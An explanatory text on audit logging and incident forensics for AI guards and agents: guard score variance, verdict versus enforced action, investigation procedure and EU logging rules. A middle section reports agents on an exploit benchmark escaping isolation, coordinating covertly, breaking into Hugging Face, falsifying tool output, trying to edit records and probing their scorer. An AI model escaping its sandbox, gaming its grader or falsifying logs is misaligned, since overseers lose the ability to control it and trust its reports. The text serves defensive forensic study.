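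Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, measured these effects in text classifiers. They trained 180 small models on public datasets, such as film reviews and news articles, and ran each on the same texts under different serving conditions. Repeated runs under identical conditions gave exactly the same scores. At full precision, changing only the batch size changed no labels. In bf16, a 16-bit number format that many servers use, it shifted up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between labels. Labels changed mainly where the top two were almost tied.

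They also found that padding can change a classifier's label, for a reason unrelated to rounding. A server pads the shorter texts in a batch with blanks so that all have the same length. In some of the classifiers, padding on the left changed the position numbers of the real words, so the model received a different input. About one in five comparisons in those classifiers gave a different label. Numbering only the real words removed the effect, and two modern pretrained models showed no label changes from padding. A company that runs its own classifier can test for this fault by scoring the same text with different amounts of padding.

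### How close the score was to the threshold

A rerun is least reliable when the original score was near the threshold, as 0.74 is to 0.70. This is because of the way many guards compute their scores. For example, *Regime-Conditional Verification* describes reading Llama Guard 3's verdict from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe", with a threshold of 0.5.

 With only two candidate words, as in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), the guard's score depends on the difference *d* between the model's raw values for "unsafe" and "safe":

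```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-d))
```

If the output guard works this way, a score of 0.74 corresponds to a *d* of about 1.05, and 0.70 to about 0.85. A rounding error of 0.2 in *d* could turn the block into an allow. The same error would move a score of 0.99 only to about 0.988, because the curve is almost flat there.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility*. They ran four language models 50 times on the same questions, batched with different other prompts, on four types of processor. About 90% of the word probabilities they recorded varied by less than 0.01%, mostly because they were close to 0. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied noticeably, and larger batches increased the variation. The results were similar for every model and processor, so switching to another model of the same kind would probably not help.

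Hosted services can also give different results for the same input. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested five commercial models that choose between two options and report a probability. The researchers sent each model 50 questions twice. Four models made the same choice every time, and the fifth did so for 96% of the questions. The probabilities were less stable. One model's changed by 0.014 on average and by 0.070 at most, and another's changed by as much as 0.089. A change of just over 0.04 in the wrong direction would reverse the verdict on p3.

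Exact repetition is possible, but it requires more computation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations in September 2025 so that the batch no longer affected them. An 8-billion-parameter model then gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but the server handled about 61.5% less work. LLM-42, another project, enforces repeatability only for the requests that need it, so the extra computation is roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. A company that hosts its own guard could use this approach for the guard and leave the main model unchanged.

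### What a rerun is evidence of

Suppose the company still has output-guard 3.1, policy 12 and the stored context, and runs the guard 100 times on p3. The scores range from 0.68 to 0.78, and 90 of them reach 0.70, so the recorded block is the expected result. The other 10 runs return "allow", so an investigator who reran the guard only once could have concluded that the record was false.

If all 100 scores were near 0.20, numerical variation would be an unlikely cause of such a large gap, although Kasa and colleagues did find shifts of that size in extreme cases. The investigator would have good reason to check whether the payload store returned the wrong draft, the provider replaced the model without changing its name, or someone altered the record.

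If the original verdict is missing, the same 100 runs suggest that the guard would probably have blocked the draft, but they can't show that it did. More runs don't correct an error that affects all of them, such as one caused by a changed model.

Results over many requests are easier to reproduce than a single verdict. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) tested a guard that uses a language model to score an agent's actions. The model ran on a hosted service that doesn't return exactly the same values each time, even at temperature zero. Over three runs, a summary measure of the guard's errors stayed between 0.372 and 0.378. A company can therefore rerun a retired guard on 10,000 old drafts to estimate how often it made mistakes, even if some individual verdicts differ from the originals.

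An investigator can also rerun the same draft with the current guard and policy to learn whether the company would stop it today. The investigator's report should keep that result separate from any claim about April.

### When the action differs from the verdict

Even a perfectly reconstructed verdict may not match what the gateway did. The log needs a separate field to explain each kind of difference:

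| Situation | Verdict | Enforced action | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode (a guard on trial) | Block | Draft released | The guard's mode at the time |
| Override | Block | Draft released | Who released it, and a reference to the verdict |
| Timeout | None | Release or refusal, depending on the settings | The time limit and the rule for timeouts |
| Guard error, fail open | None | Draft released | The error and the rule for errors |
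| Guard error, fail closed | None | Refusal sent | The error and the rule for errors |

When an employee overrides the guard, the gateway records the employee's decision as a new event and keeps the guard's original verdict. If the gateway changed "block" to "allow" when the employee released the draft, the company could no longer count how often its employees disagree with the guard. A recorded timeout is more informative than a missing finish record, because the record shows that the gateway stopped waiting and what it did instead.

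Guards that fail open are the easiest to misread. In the airline study, Reddy and colleagues set up their gates so that if one raises an exception (an error that stops its code), the software records the error and lets the call through. They did this so that a bug in a gate wouldn't block legitimate work. If a gate didn't reject a call, that can therefore mean that it found nothing wrong or that it crashed. A later gate may also not have run, because the software runs the gates in order and stops at the first rejection.

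A report that counts everything except blocks as "allowed" would include these crashes, along with missing verdicts. When a guard crashes, the gateway detects the failure, so it should record the outcome as "error", never "allow".

Replaying a log can cause the opposite mistake. The airline benchmark scores an agent by repeating its recorded actions in a fresh copy of the database, which has no gates. Reddy and colleagues had to remove the rejected calls from the history first, or the replay would have made changes that the gates had prevented. Removing them was sensible for scoring, but an audit log should keep the rejected calls and mark them as not executed, because they are the evidence that the gates blocked something.

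### Counting a guard's interventions

Some guards change an action instead of blocking it, so keeping both versions is especially important. In *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy*, Chauhan and Pendyala (2026) let language models manage HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers. Every 10 seconds, the model read measurements from the servers and proposed a plan to move traffic away from faulty ones. It could change a server's weight (its share of the traffic) or *drain* the server (send it no new traffic).

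Fixed rules then checked the plan. They allowed at most three actions and one drain per step, and limited any weight change to 50 points. If a model proposed cutting a weight from 100 to 20, the rules would reduce it only to 50. Someone reading only a log of executed actions would think the model had chosen 50, and someone reading only a log of proposals would think the weight had fallen to 20.

The researchers kept both the original plan and the executed one, so they could count the differences. Over 224 runs with 15 models, the rules intervened in 1.63% of steps. The rules limited a weight change in 120 steps and prevented simultaneous drains in 62. The rate was 5.2% for one of the smallest models, which tended to make sudden large changes.

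A low intervention rate is hard to interpret without the proposals. The rules never intervened against three of the models. Two were large models that consistently found the faulty servers using acceptable plans. The third, the smallest in the study, never drained a server. If the energy company's output guard blocks nothing for a month, the model's drafts may have been safe, the guard may have missed the unsafe ones, or few customers may have used the chat.

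### From a recorded decision to its effect

A log may record the right verdict and the right enforced action even if the outside world did not change accordingly. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, followed people's decisions to approve or reject an action through to the resulting data. They ran pairs of tests from the same starting point, approving the action in one and rejecting it in the other, and checked whether the action took place when approved and was prevented when rejected.

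The models themselves did well. In 300 pairs of tests with three models, none carried out a rejected action, and they completed 293 of the 300 approved ones. In several of the other seven, the model asked for confirmation again instead of acting. The software around the models was less dependable:

- CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals but failed to resume some of the approved steps after a pause. It left out 336 of 672 approved actions. After a repair to the code that restores paused work, it completed all 672.
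- Google's Agent Development Kit lost one of two approved cancellations whenever both approvals arrived in a combined reply. When they arrived separately, it completed both.
- Of 59 publicly available workflows for n8n, an automation tool, four carried out the action after a person had rejected it. Three of them never checked the person's answer. The fourth followed its route for rejections but then wrote "Approved" as the status.

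All four n8n workflows contained an approval step, so an auditor who checked only for that step would have passed them. In the CrewAI tests, a log of decisions would have shown 672 approvals but not that half the work was missing.

An approval can also go out of date. In tests with simulated bank accounts, a person approved a transfer on the condition that enough money remained in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve. With Agno, another agent framework, the transfer still went through in all four such tests for each model. The recorded approval was genuine, but its condition no longer held. A gateway that waits for approval of a refund should therefore check the conditions again just before it pays, and record the second check as a separate step.

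Deng and colleagues chose cases that were likely to expose faults, so their figures don't show how common these failures are in everyday use. For the four n8n workflows, their 95% interval runs from 2.7% to 16.2%. The faults are well established, because the researchers checked the resulting data instead of relying on the agents' reports. An operator can do the same by comparing a sample of recorded decisions with the records of the payment service or email system.

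### Reasons and causes

Many guards also record a reason for the verdict, but how far an investigator can treat it as the explanation depends on where the text came from. In the sample log of ai-tool-guard, the reason for a denial consists of the type of rule that matched and the developer's description of that rule. The matching rule did produce the verdict, but the developer may have described it badly.

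A reason written by a language model has a weaker connection to the verdict. In the HAProxy study, Chauhan and Pendyala obtained each plan first. The software then sent the model the results of checking its proposed actions, and the model wrote a rationale but couldn't change the plan. The rationale came after the plan, so it can't have caused the plan. It may still be accurate, but nothing in the procedure ensures that.

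Asking the model for its reason before its verdict would let the reason influence the verdict, but the model could still respond to something the reason leaves out. Suppose the output guard wrote, "The draft contains another customer's address." The investigator can open p3 and confirm that the address is there, but the guard might have reacted mainly to an account number in the next line.

To test this, the investigator can remove the address and run the guard many times on both versions. If the scores fall from around 0.74 to around 0.10, the address probably mattered. If they hardly move, the written reason describes the draft accurately but explains the verdict poorly. Either result describes the guard as it runs now and has the same limits as any other rerun. The log should therefore store the model's explanation in its own field, apart from the score and threshold that determined the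 verdict.

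## Investigating an incident from many traces

One trace can show why a customer received a particular answer, but an incident may involve thousands of traces. Suppose that on 2 June a customer tells the energy company that its chat gave her a stranger's address on 12 May. The complete trace of her request, c8d2, shows that the model's draft contained the address, the output guard allowed the draft, and the gateway released it. The company must then find out how many other customers received someone else's details, when the fault began and whether it is still occurring.

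### The procedure

1. **Preserve the log and its digests.** Before anyone repairs anything, the company suspends routine deletion and saves the log, the payload store, the settings history and the latest anchors. Repairs often destroy evidence, because engineers tend to replace a faulty machine with a clean one.
2. **Work on a copy.** The investigator checks the copy against the anchored digests and leaves the original alone. A mistaken command then costs an hour instead of the evidence.
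3. **Fix the scope.** The investigator writes down the questions, the dates and the systems before searching, and notes any later change to them.
4. **Join records from independent sources.** The gateway's log can't reveal a fault that misled the gateway itself.
5. **Build a timeline.** All times go into one time zone, with an estimate of how far each source's clock may be wrong.
6. **Label each statement.** A statement is *recorded* if a record contains it, *inferred* if it follows from records and an assumption, and *unknown* if the evidence doesn't settle it.
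7. **Keep the queries.** Another investigator should be able to run the same searches on the same copy and get the same results.

In this case, the billing system's own log provides the missing piece. On 12 May, the billing system sometimes returned the wrong account when the output guard looked up the customer's address, so the guard compared a stranger's address with the stranger's account and found nothing wrong. In the gateway's log, every one of these requests looks normal. The investigator finds them by comparing two logs, and saves the query with its result:

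```
copy      audit log, digest 5b1e; billing log, digest c407
period    1 May 00:00 to 3 June 00:00 (UTC)
select    requests where the account returned by the billing
          system differs from the account of the logged-in customer
result    37 requests, 31 released answers with another
          customer's details
run       3 June, query version 4
```

The timeline can then separate what the company knows from what it believes:

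| Time on 12 May | Statement | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:10 | The company installed a billing update | Recorded | Installation log |
| 09:14 | The billing system first returned a wrong account | Recorded | Billing log and chat log |
| 14:02 | The output guard allowed the draft for request c8d2 | Recorded | Gateway log |
| 17:30 | The company removed the update, and the errors stopped | Recorded | Installation log and billing log |
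| | The update caused the errors | Inferred | They began and ended with it |
| | How many of the 31 customers read the address | Unknown | No system records it |

### The attack on Hugging Face

A much larger incident in July 2026 tested each part of this procedure. OpenAI was running its models as agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well models exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they exchanged messages through a shared internal service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

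The two main accounts, both published on 26 August, are OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

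Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems started a separate investigation. OpenAI describes how the two companies' records came together on 20 July:

- OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an account that the agents had used at another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response.
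- Hugging Face had found the hostname of OpenAI's internal service in its investigation.
- Hugging Face had also found the same outside account.

The matching hostname was much stronger evidence of a single attack than a shared credential. The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where other intruders could have found them too, so two separate attacks could have used the same credential.

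OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about scanning within the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. OpenAI says its incident response leaders still did not know about the message board or recognise its significance. The cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

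Somebody had therefore already recorded an important fact, but it hadn't reached the people who needed it. An investigator should search closed alerts and old incident tickets as well as the system's logs, particularly to establish when the operator could first have known.

### What the outside investigators could examine

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. OpenAI limited the scope to 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material the three reviewed dated from 7 July or later. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, their actions, their reasoning, any concealment, collaboration between agents and the effect of the test itself. The scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and OpenAI's own response.

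The investigators' main evidence was a copy of the message board and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's reasoning and actions. In the copy of the board, about 1.2 million entries followed the agents' usual convention for starting a message. Most of these entries were fragments of files. After reassembling them, the investigators identified about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers.

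The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure logs, although they could ask for more data. They also couldn't rerun the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind about 95% of them. OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers had no access to the model.

| | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Message board, agents' transcripts, interviews | Security alerts, records of network requests, preserved files, agents' transcripts | An agent's logs from an outside code sandbox, and its own platform logs |
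| Period | 26 June to 13 July | 20 April to 20 July in its table of events | 9 to 13 July |

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their review was not fully independent. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. It could also remove non-public information from their report, and it gave feedback on drafts. They say that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that some of their editorial decisions were affected by wanting to encourage other companies to invite investigators.

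The fixed scope helps in the same way. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The outside review covers neither in detail, and a reader who didn't know the dates it covers might take the lack of detail as evidence that nothing happened.

Preserving the evidence was harder than setting the dates. On 6 July, OpenAI switched to a new copy of the shared service, and the switch cleared the earlier message board. OpenAI had preserved the old service's storage, and its table of events includes a message from May, so at least some of the history survived. But the outside investigators saw only one transcript from before the switch.

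OpenAI copied the later message board on 20 July, a week after the period in scope ended. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the service. Wijk and colleagues saw agents try to delete or edit messages but found no successful attempt. They consider it unlikely that anyone materially altered the copy, though they can't rule it out. If OpenAI had anchored a digest of the board on 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether anything written up to then had been changed.

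### How more data changed the account

The investigators submitted a report after each visit, and each time new data led to large revisions.

| Visit | Transcripts available | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | Too little time and too much doubt about the data for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but most of the relevant activity still missing |
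| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A chronology based on nearly all the agents that used the main board |

The first 285 transcripts came from searches for signs of known steps in the attack. This is a sensible way to start, but it tends to find more of what the searcher already knows about. The final set came mainly from a simpler rule, which selected every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board in a particular form. Anyone with the original data could repeat that search.

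The energy company would make the same mistake if its investigator selected only traces in which the output guard had blocked an address. That sample would contain none of the 31 harmful answers. The query above avoids this because it selects traces by a mismatch between two logs, regardless of what the guard decided.

To test how much was missing, the investigators also took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. In the second visit's data, 15 of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent. OpenAI traced six with a more detailed search. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 relevant messages and traced 25%, so the investigators had been working with a minority of the activity.

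After receiving the larger set, Wijk and colleagues drew a new sample of 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 of them. For another six, they identified the agent, or a script it had written, but not the action. They could not identify who wrote the remaining message. They conclude that agents in their data wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. The sample supports this reasonably well. If the true share were exactly 95%, a random sample of 100 would contain 99 or more traceable messages only about 4% of the time.

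The figure for activity is lower, a little over 90%, because many transcripts ended early or lost work when an agent's computing environment was reset. Both figures cover only the main message board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere.

This test works because the messages and the transcripts came from different places. A gateway operator can run a similar test by taking 100 answers at random from the chat application's list and looking for each one's trace in the gateway's log. A sample drawn from the log itself can't reveal missing traces, because it includes only answers that have one.

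With more data, the investigators corrected their interpretations as well as their totals. They had thought the word "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was the name of a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent, usually one assigning work to hundreds of others. Investigators should keep old drafts and the queries behind them, because such a mistake may have affected several conclusions.

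### Reconstructing the times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To build a timeline, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date. They then spread the steps between two known times evenly:

```
time of step k = t0 + (k / n) × (t1 - t0)
```

Here t0 and t1 are the known times and *n* is the number of steps from one to the other. If an agent learned that it was 10:00 and, 20 steps later, that it was 10:10, the formula puts the fifth step at 10:02:30. The estimate will be wrong if one of the steps took eight minutes and the others a few seconds each.

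To measure the error, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Over about 139,000 cases, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the largest error was about nine hours. Known times tend to be close together, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without one. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the reconstructed times for these were accurate to within a few minutes.

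An inferred time can place an event in the right part of a day, but it can't establish which of two actions 30 seconds apart came first. If the order matters, the investigator needs a sequence number or a message that refers to the earlier action.

### Comparing the accounts

The two reports agree closely on the main events of the attack:

| Event (UTC) | Wijk and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
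| An agent found working Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, about 09:40 | 10 July, 09:41 |
| A Hugging Face server first returned internal data | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July, 04:38 |
| An agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, about 16:00 | 11 July, 16:07 |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the two accounts were independent, because accounts that share a source can repeat the same error. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but they relied on timelines from OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details, and their own work informed OpenAI's report.

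The two reports also differ in other places. OpenAI reports that the agent found 14 valid credentials, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. OpenAI dates the first message between agents after the service was replaced to 16:01 on 8 July. The outside investigators put the first message on the main board at about 23:00, roughly seven hours after the agent that sent it discovered it could write there. OpenAI may have counted an early test entry as a message, in which case both reports describe the same records correctly but label them differently.

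The reports disagree most about motive. OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think most agents wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. A language model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found interest in the scorer in 97 cases and interest in solutions or other agents' work in 89. When it had to choose one main motive, it chose the scorer in about 60% of cases and solutions or other agents' work in about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully. Most agents apparently had both aims, so the reports may differ mostly in emphasis, but any statement about motive belongs under "inferred".

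Hugging Face's technical account of the same events, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. Hugging Face recovered them from an agent's logs on an outside code sandbox, then matched them with records from its own servers. It grouped the actions into about 6,280 clusters.

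The start of that timeline doesn't quite match OpenAI's. OpenAI dates the first code execution in what appears to be the same sandbox to 08:30 on 9 July, six hours after Hugging Face's first recorded action. Hugging Face counted submissions to an evaluation as actions, as well as commands, so the earliest actions may not have run any code. If both companies kept their records, someone with access to both sets could check this in minutes.

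The number of actions can also be misleading, because most of the 17,600 failed, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also quotes a statement that the agent issued every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result. If a log recorded the command names but not their settings, these commands would look like real attempts to destroy data.

### Language models as log readers

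People could not have read all this material in the time available. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using language-model agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The outside investigators at OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, trace messages to their authors and write summaries. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and the model's analysis alone came to well over a thousand pages.

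The Stack reports that the safeguards on US companies' models hindered Hugging Face's responders because the safeguards couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. OpenAI's investigators encountered similar blocks until OpenAI gave them a version without the cyber safeguards. An operator that expects to use a language model in an emergency should test it on realistic attack logs beforehand.

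Wijk and colleagues found GPT-5.6 Sol useful but often unreliable. It made several kinds of error:

- It left a large amount of data out of an early draft of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time.
- It reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
- It tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one summary, it failed to make clear that an agent's action had been malicious and deceptive.
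- It returned ten examples of agents that had supposedly considered alerting a person, of which only three to six were real.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. The investigators didn't notice it lying to them, but they weren't confident they would have recognised a lie. They thought reading so many transcripts about agents cooperating might even make the model more inclined to cooperate with them.

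They checked the model's work by reading selected passages, tracing messages back to transcripts and comparing reconstructed times with known ones, but they still had to rely on it for much of the analysis. They think a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of its errors, and they are less confident in their findings than they would be for a smaller incident that people could read for themselves. They also say they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without the model.

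The risk is easier to manage if the model returns record identifiers with each finding, so that a person can open the records. The investigator can then estimate both kinds of error by sampling. Suppose a model reads 10,000 of the energy company's traces and flags 200 as privacy failures. A person reads 50 of the flagged traces and agrees with 40, which suggests about 160 real failures among the 200. The person also reads 200 of the unflagged traces and finds one failure, which suggests about 49 among all 9,800 unflagged traces.

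The second estimate is very rough, because one failure in a sample of 200 is compatible with anything from one or two missed cases to about 270. Reading more of the unflagged traces would narrow the range. An investigator who reads only what the model has flagged can't estimate the number of missed cases.

The wording of the question also affects the result. When Wijk and colleagues asked how many agents had shown interest in altering their transcripts, a strict reading gave at least 20%, while looser criteria that included related behaviour gave about 50%. Both figures are hard to interpret without the instructions that produced them. For a language model, the saved query therefore needs to include the prompt, the model's version and its full output, since a second run may give a different answer.

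### A second record from outside the system

Wijk and colleagues found that at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool output, all of it in small tests that were easy to recognise. They may have missed subtler cases. A hash chain would not have exposed the falsified output, because it was already false when it entered the transcript.

OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with this finding. The two reports may refer to different copies of the record, but neither explains the difference. Resolving it would require identifying which log each report refers to and comparing how the two logs record the same actions.

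If a monitored system writes a record or can influence it, investigators need a second record from outside that system. When the energy company's model uses a tool to issue refunds, the gateway records the request and the tool's reply. The payment service should keep its own record where neither the model nor the tool can change it. A false reply of "refund declined" would then conflict with a payment in the service's log.

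The second record must be independent in practice, because two logs fed by the same tool will contain the same false reply. In the July incident, Hugging Face's platform logs were useful partly because OpenAI's agents had not written them and OpenAI did not maintain them.

### Finding the right records

A search's *precision* is the fraction of its results that are correct. In a synthetic incident, the guard search described earlier had a precision of 1.0 on a structured field and 0.013 on plain text. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched for one agent delegating work to another, the structured search again had a precision of 1.0, and the text search did slightly better than before, at 0.077, or about one correct result in 13.

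Precision doesn't measure how many relevant records a search misses. A structured search for "block" could be perfectly precise and still miss every trace in which a guard crashed before returning a verdict.

In the OpenAI investigation, the agents had invented their own conventions for messages, so the investigators had to write text patterns to sort them. The patterns assigned a type to about 93% of the entries, mostly file fragments. However, the patterns returned 351 results for one kind of automatic message, and the investigators expected most of these to be false matches. They got better classifications by reading each message with the surrounding transcript, which required tracing the message to its author first.

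The text in a log is a poor substitute for a record of who acted. *Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, reports an experiment on assigning responsibility without logs, in which attribution was correct only about 21–24% of the time after the agents' identities were removed. That figure should be compared with chance, which depends on the number of candidates. With four agents, for example, random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The result applies to the agents and tasks in that experiment, but an operator can easily avoid the problem by including the writer and the component in every record.

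### Delay and coverage

Investigations often begin long after the event. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, but OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its own agents. Other delays in 2026 were longer. Anthropic's July disclosure covered test runs going back to April. OpenAI learned in August that a Medicare portal, part of the US public health insurance system, had been accessed in June.

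If an operator deletes payloads after 30 days, an investigation that begins two or three months after the incident will have the verdicts but not the texts they refer to. Backups of settings, old guard versions and the logs of outside services may also be gone by then. The shortest retention period among these sources limits what the investigator can reconstruct, so an operator should compare the retention periods before an incident.

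An investigator also needs to know which activity the monitors covered. OpenAI says it had previously focused its monitoring of models' reasoning on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs like those in the attack. It now aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. In an October 2026 estimate, 75–94% of certain internal OpenAI agent traffic was eligible for monitoring. Activity outside a monitor's coverage should go into the timeline as unexamined, since an investigator can't infer anything about it from the absence of an alert.

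OpenAI also says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded that system after studying this incident, so the test favours the system. A better test would use incidents the designers had not seen and count false alarms as well as the attacks the system caught.

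## Who must keep these logs, for how long, and who answers for them

The energy company's investigation of 12 May found that 31 answers disclosed other customers' details because the billing system had given the output guard the wrong account. It did not establish who was answerable for those answers. The gateway's log isn't enough to determine that, because it records only what the software did. The company also needs records of people's decisions, such as who approved the guard's policy and who allowed the billing update to go live.

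### From a verdict to the person who approved the policy

Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose keeping both kinds of record in one append-only log. Software adds the technical events, such as a finished deployment or a change to a guard's settings. People add their decisions to the same sequence, as one of three types of event:

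- An *approval* authorises something, such as the release of a new version.
- A *waiver* permits a departure from a normal control, for a limited time or a limited use.
- An *attestation* is a signed-off statement of fact, for example that an evaluation is complete.

Each decision names its owner, the reason, the versions it applies to, any limits, and supporting documents such as test reports. The version identifiers connect the two kinds of event. Record 7 of request 7f3a contains "policy 12", so an investigator can search for the decision that put policy 12 into use:

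```
event        approval
time         2026-04-02T15:20:00Z
applies to   output-guard 3.1, policy 12
owner        head of customer data
reason       test report 88: blocked 96 of 100 planted addresses
limits       billing chat only
```

Suppose the guard missed the other four addresses because each was split over several lines. A director signs a waiver that lets the guard run with this fault until 30 June while engineers repair it. If a split address reaches a customer on 20 June, the log shows that the company knew of the risk and who accepted it. If one reaches a customer on 5 July, the waiver has expired and nobody has authorised the company to keep running the guard with the fault.

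A program can look for such cases before anyone complains. Ojewale and colleagues suggest stricter rules for high-risk systems, one of which might require an approval before every deployment. The energy company could search each night for verdicts whose policy had no valid approval at the time. An employee who changed the policy informally would then have to explain the change the next day.

The May incident shows why the search shouldn't stop at the guard. Policy 12 worked as its owner had approved it, and the error came from the billing update, so the company needs the record of that update's approval. If the billing team approves changes by email, the trail ends at the gateway. For a missing record that belongs to another company, Ojewale and colleagues propose that the supplier publish a signed pointer to it with a few harmless fields, such as the model version, and keep the rest private.

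A logged approval doesn't prove that the approver was at fault. A manager who relied on a misleading test report would leave the same approval record as one who never opened the report. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that the log gives the order of events but not their causes, and Shah and Kathrotia distinguish tracing a technical failure from allocating legal or organisational responsibility.

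### What the proof of concept shows

Ojewale and colleagues built a small Python library to test the design. It adds events from model training and a web service to a single hash-chained file, and has three typed commands for recording approvals, waivers and attestations. This is good evidence that the parts of the design work together and that a compliance officer can record a decision without touching the application's code.

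The paper by Ojewale and colleagues is not evidence of how the design performs. It calls the overhead modest but reports no measurements of delay, storage or behaviour under load. The two incidents it discusses, at a bank and in a health system, are hypothetical, and it leaves the question of how auditors would use such a log to future studies.

The library also lacks some of what a gateway would need. Its web-service component records digests of requests and answers and the response time. The wider design includes an event for a triggered guard, but a developer would have to add it. The approval command asks for the owner's name, but the paper describes no check that the person typing is that owner. Signatures, which are optional in the wider design, would help with this.

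Because the chain has no secret key and no anchor, replaying it is not enough to confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that it is.

### Who may write, read, export and delete

The proof of concept also leaves out confidentiality, so an operator has to decide separately who can do what with the log. The energy company might divide the work as follows:

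| Role | Add records | Read the log | Read payloads | Export | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Recovery process | Closing records only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Engineers | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Investigators | Corrections only | Yes | For an open case | Request it | No |
| Data protection team | Approvals and waivers | Yes | For an open case | Approve it | Approve it |
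| Storage administrators | No | No | No | Carry it out | Carry it out |

Nobody in this arrangement can remove a record of their own mistake without help. An administrator can delete files only after the data protection team approves, and that team has no access to the files. A small company may have to give one person several of these roles, which makes an anchor held outside the company more important.

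Reading a record doesn't change it, so the company should log each read separately. A digest can show that someone changed a record, but not that an employee looked up a neighbour's questions about an unpaid bill. Each log entry should include who read what, when and for which case, and how many records the search returned.

The access record can also show what the company knew. If an engineer opened the trace of request c8d2 on 15 May, the company can't claim that it first heard of the problem from the customer on 2 June. Access records need similar protection because they may contain personal data themselves, such as a customer's name that an employee searched for.

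Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging access to exports in the same way. They also warn that keeping logs should not become an excuse for watching workers or users. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, describes similar conditions in a draft international standard. An outside party may receive logs only if it has permission and can guarantee that it will store them securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. The company should keep a list of every export, because it will need to contact each recipient if it later has to erase something.

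### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logging for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), includes a system for promotions at work and a system for insulin delivery among the examples in its guide to the logging rules.

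The duty has three main parts:

- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- **Article 19** requires the *provider*, broadly the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to keep those logs.
- **Article 26(6)** requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to keep them too.

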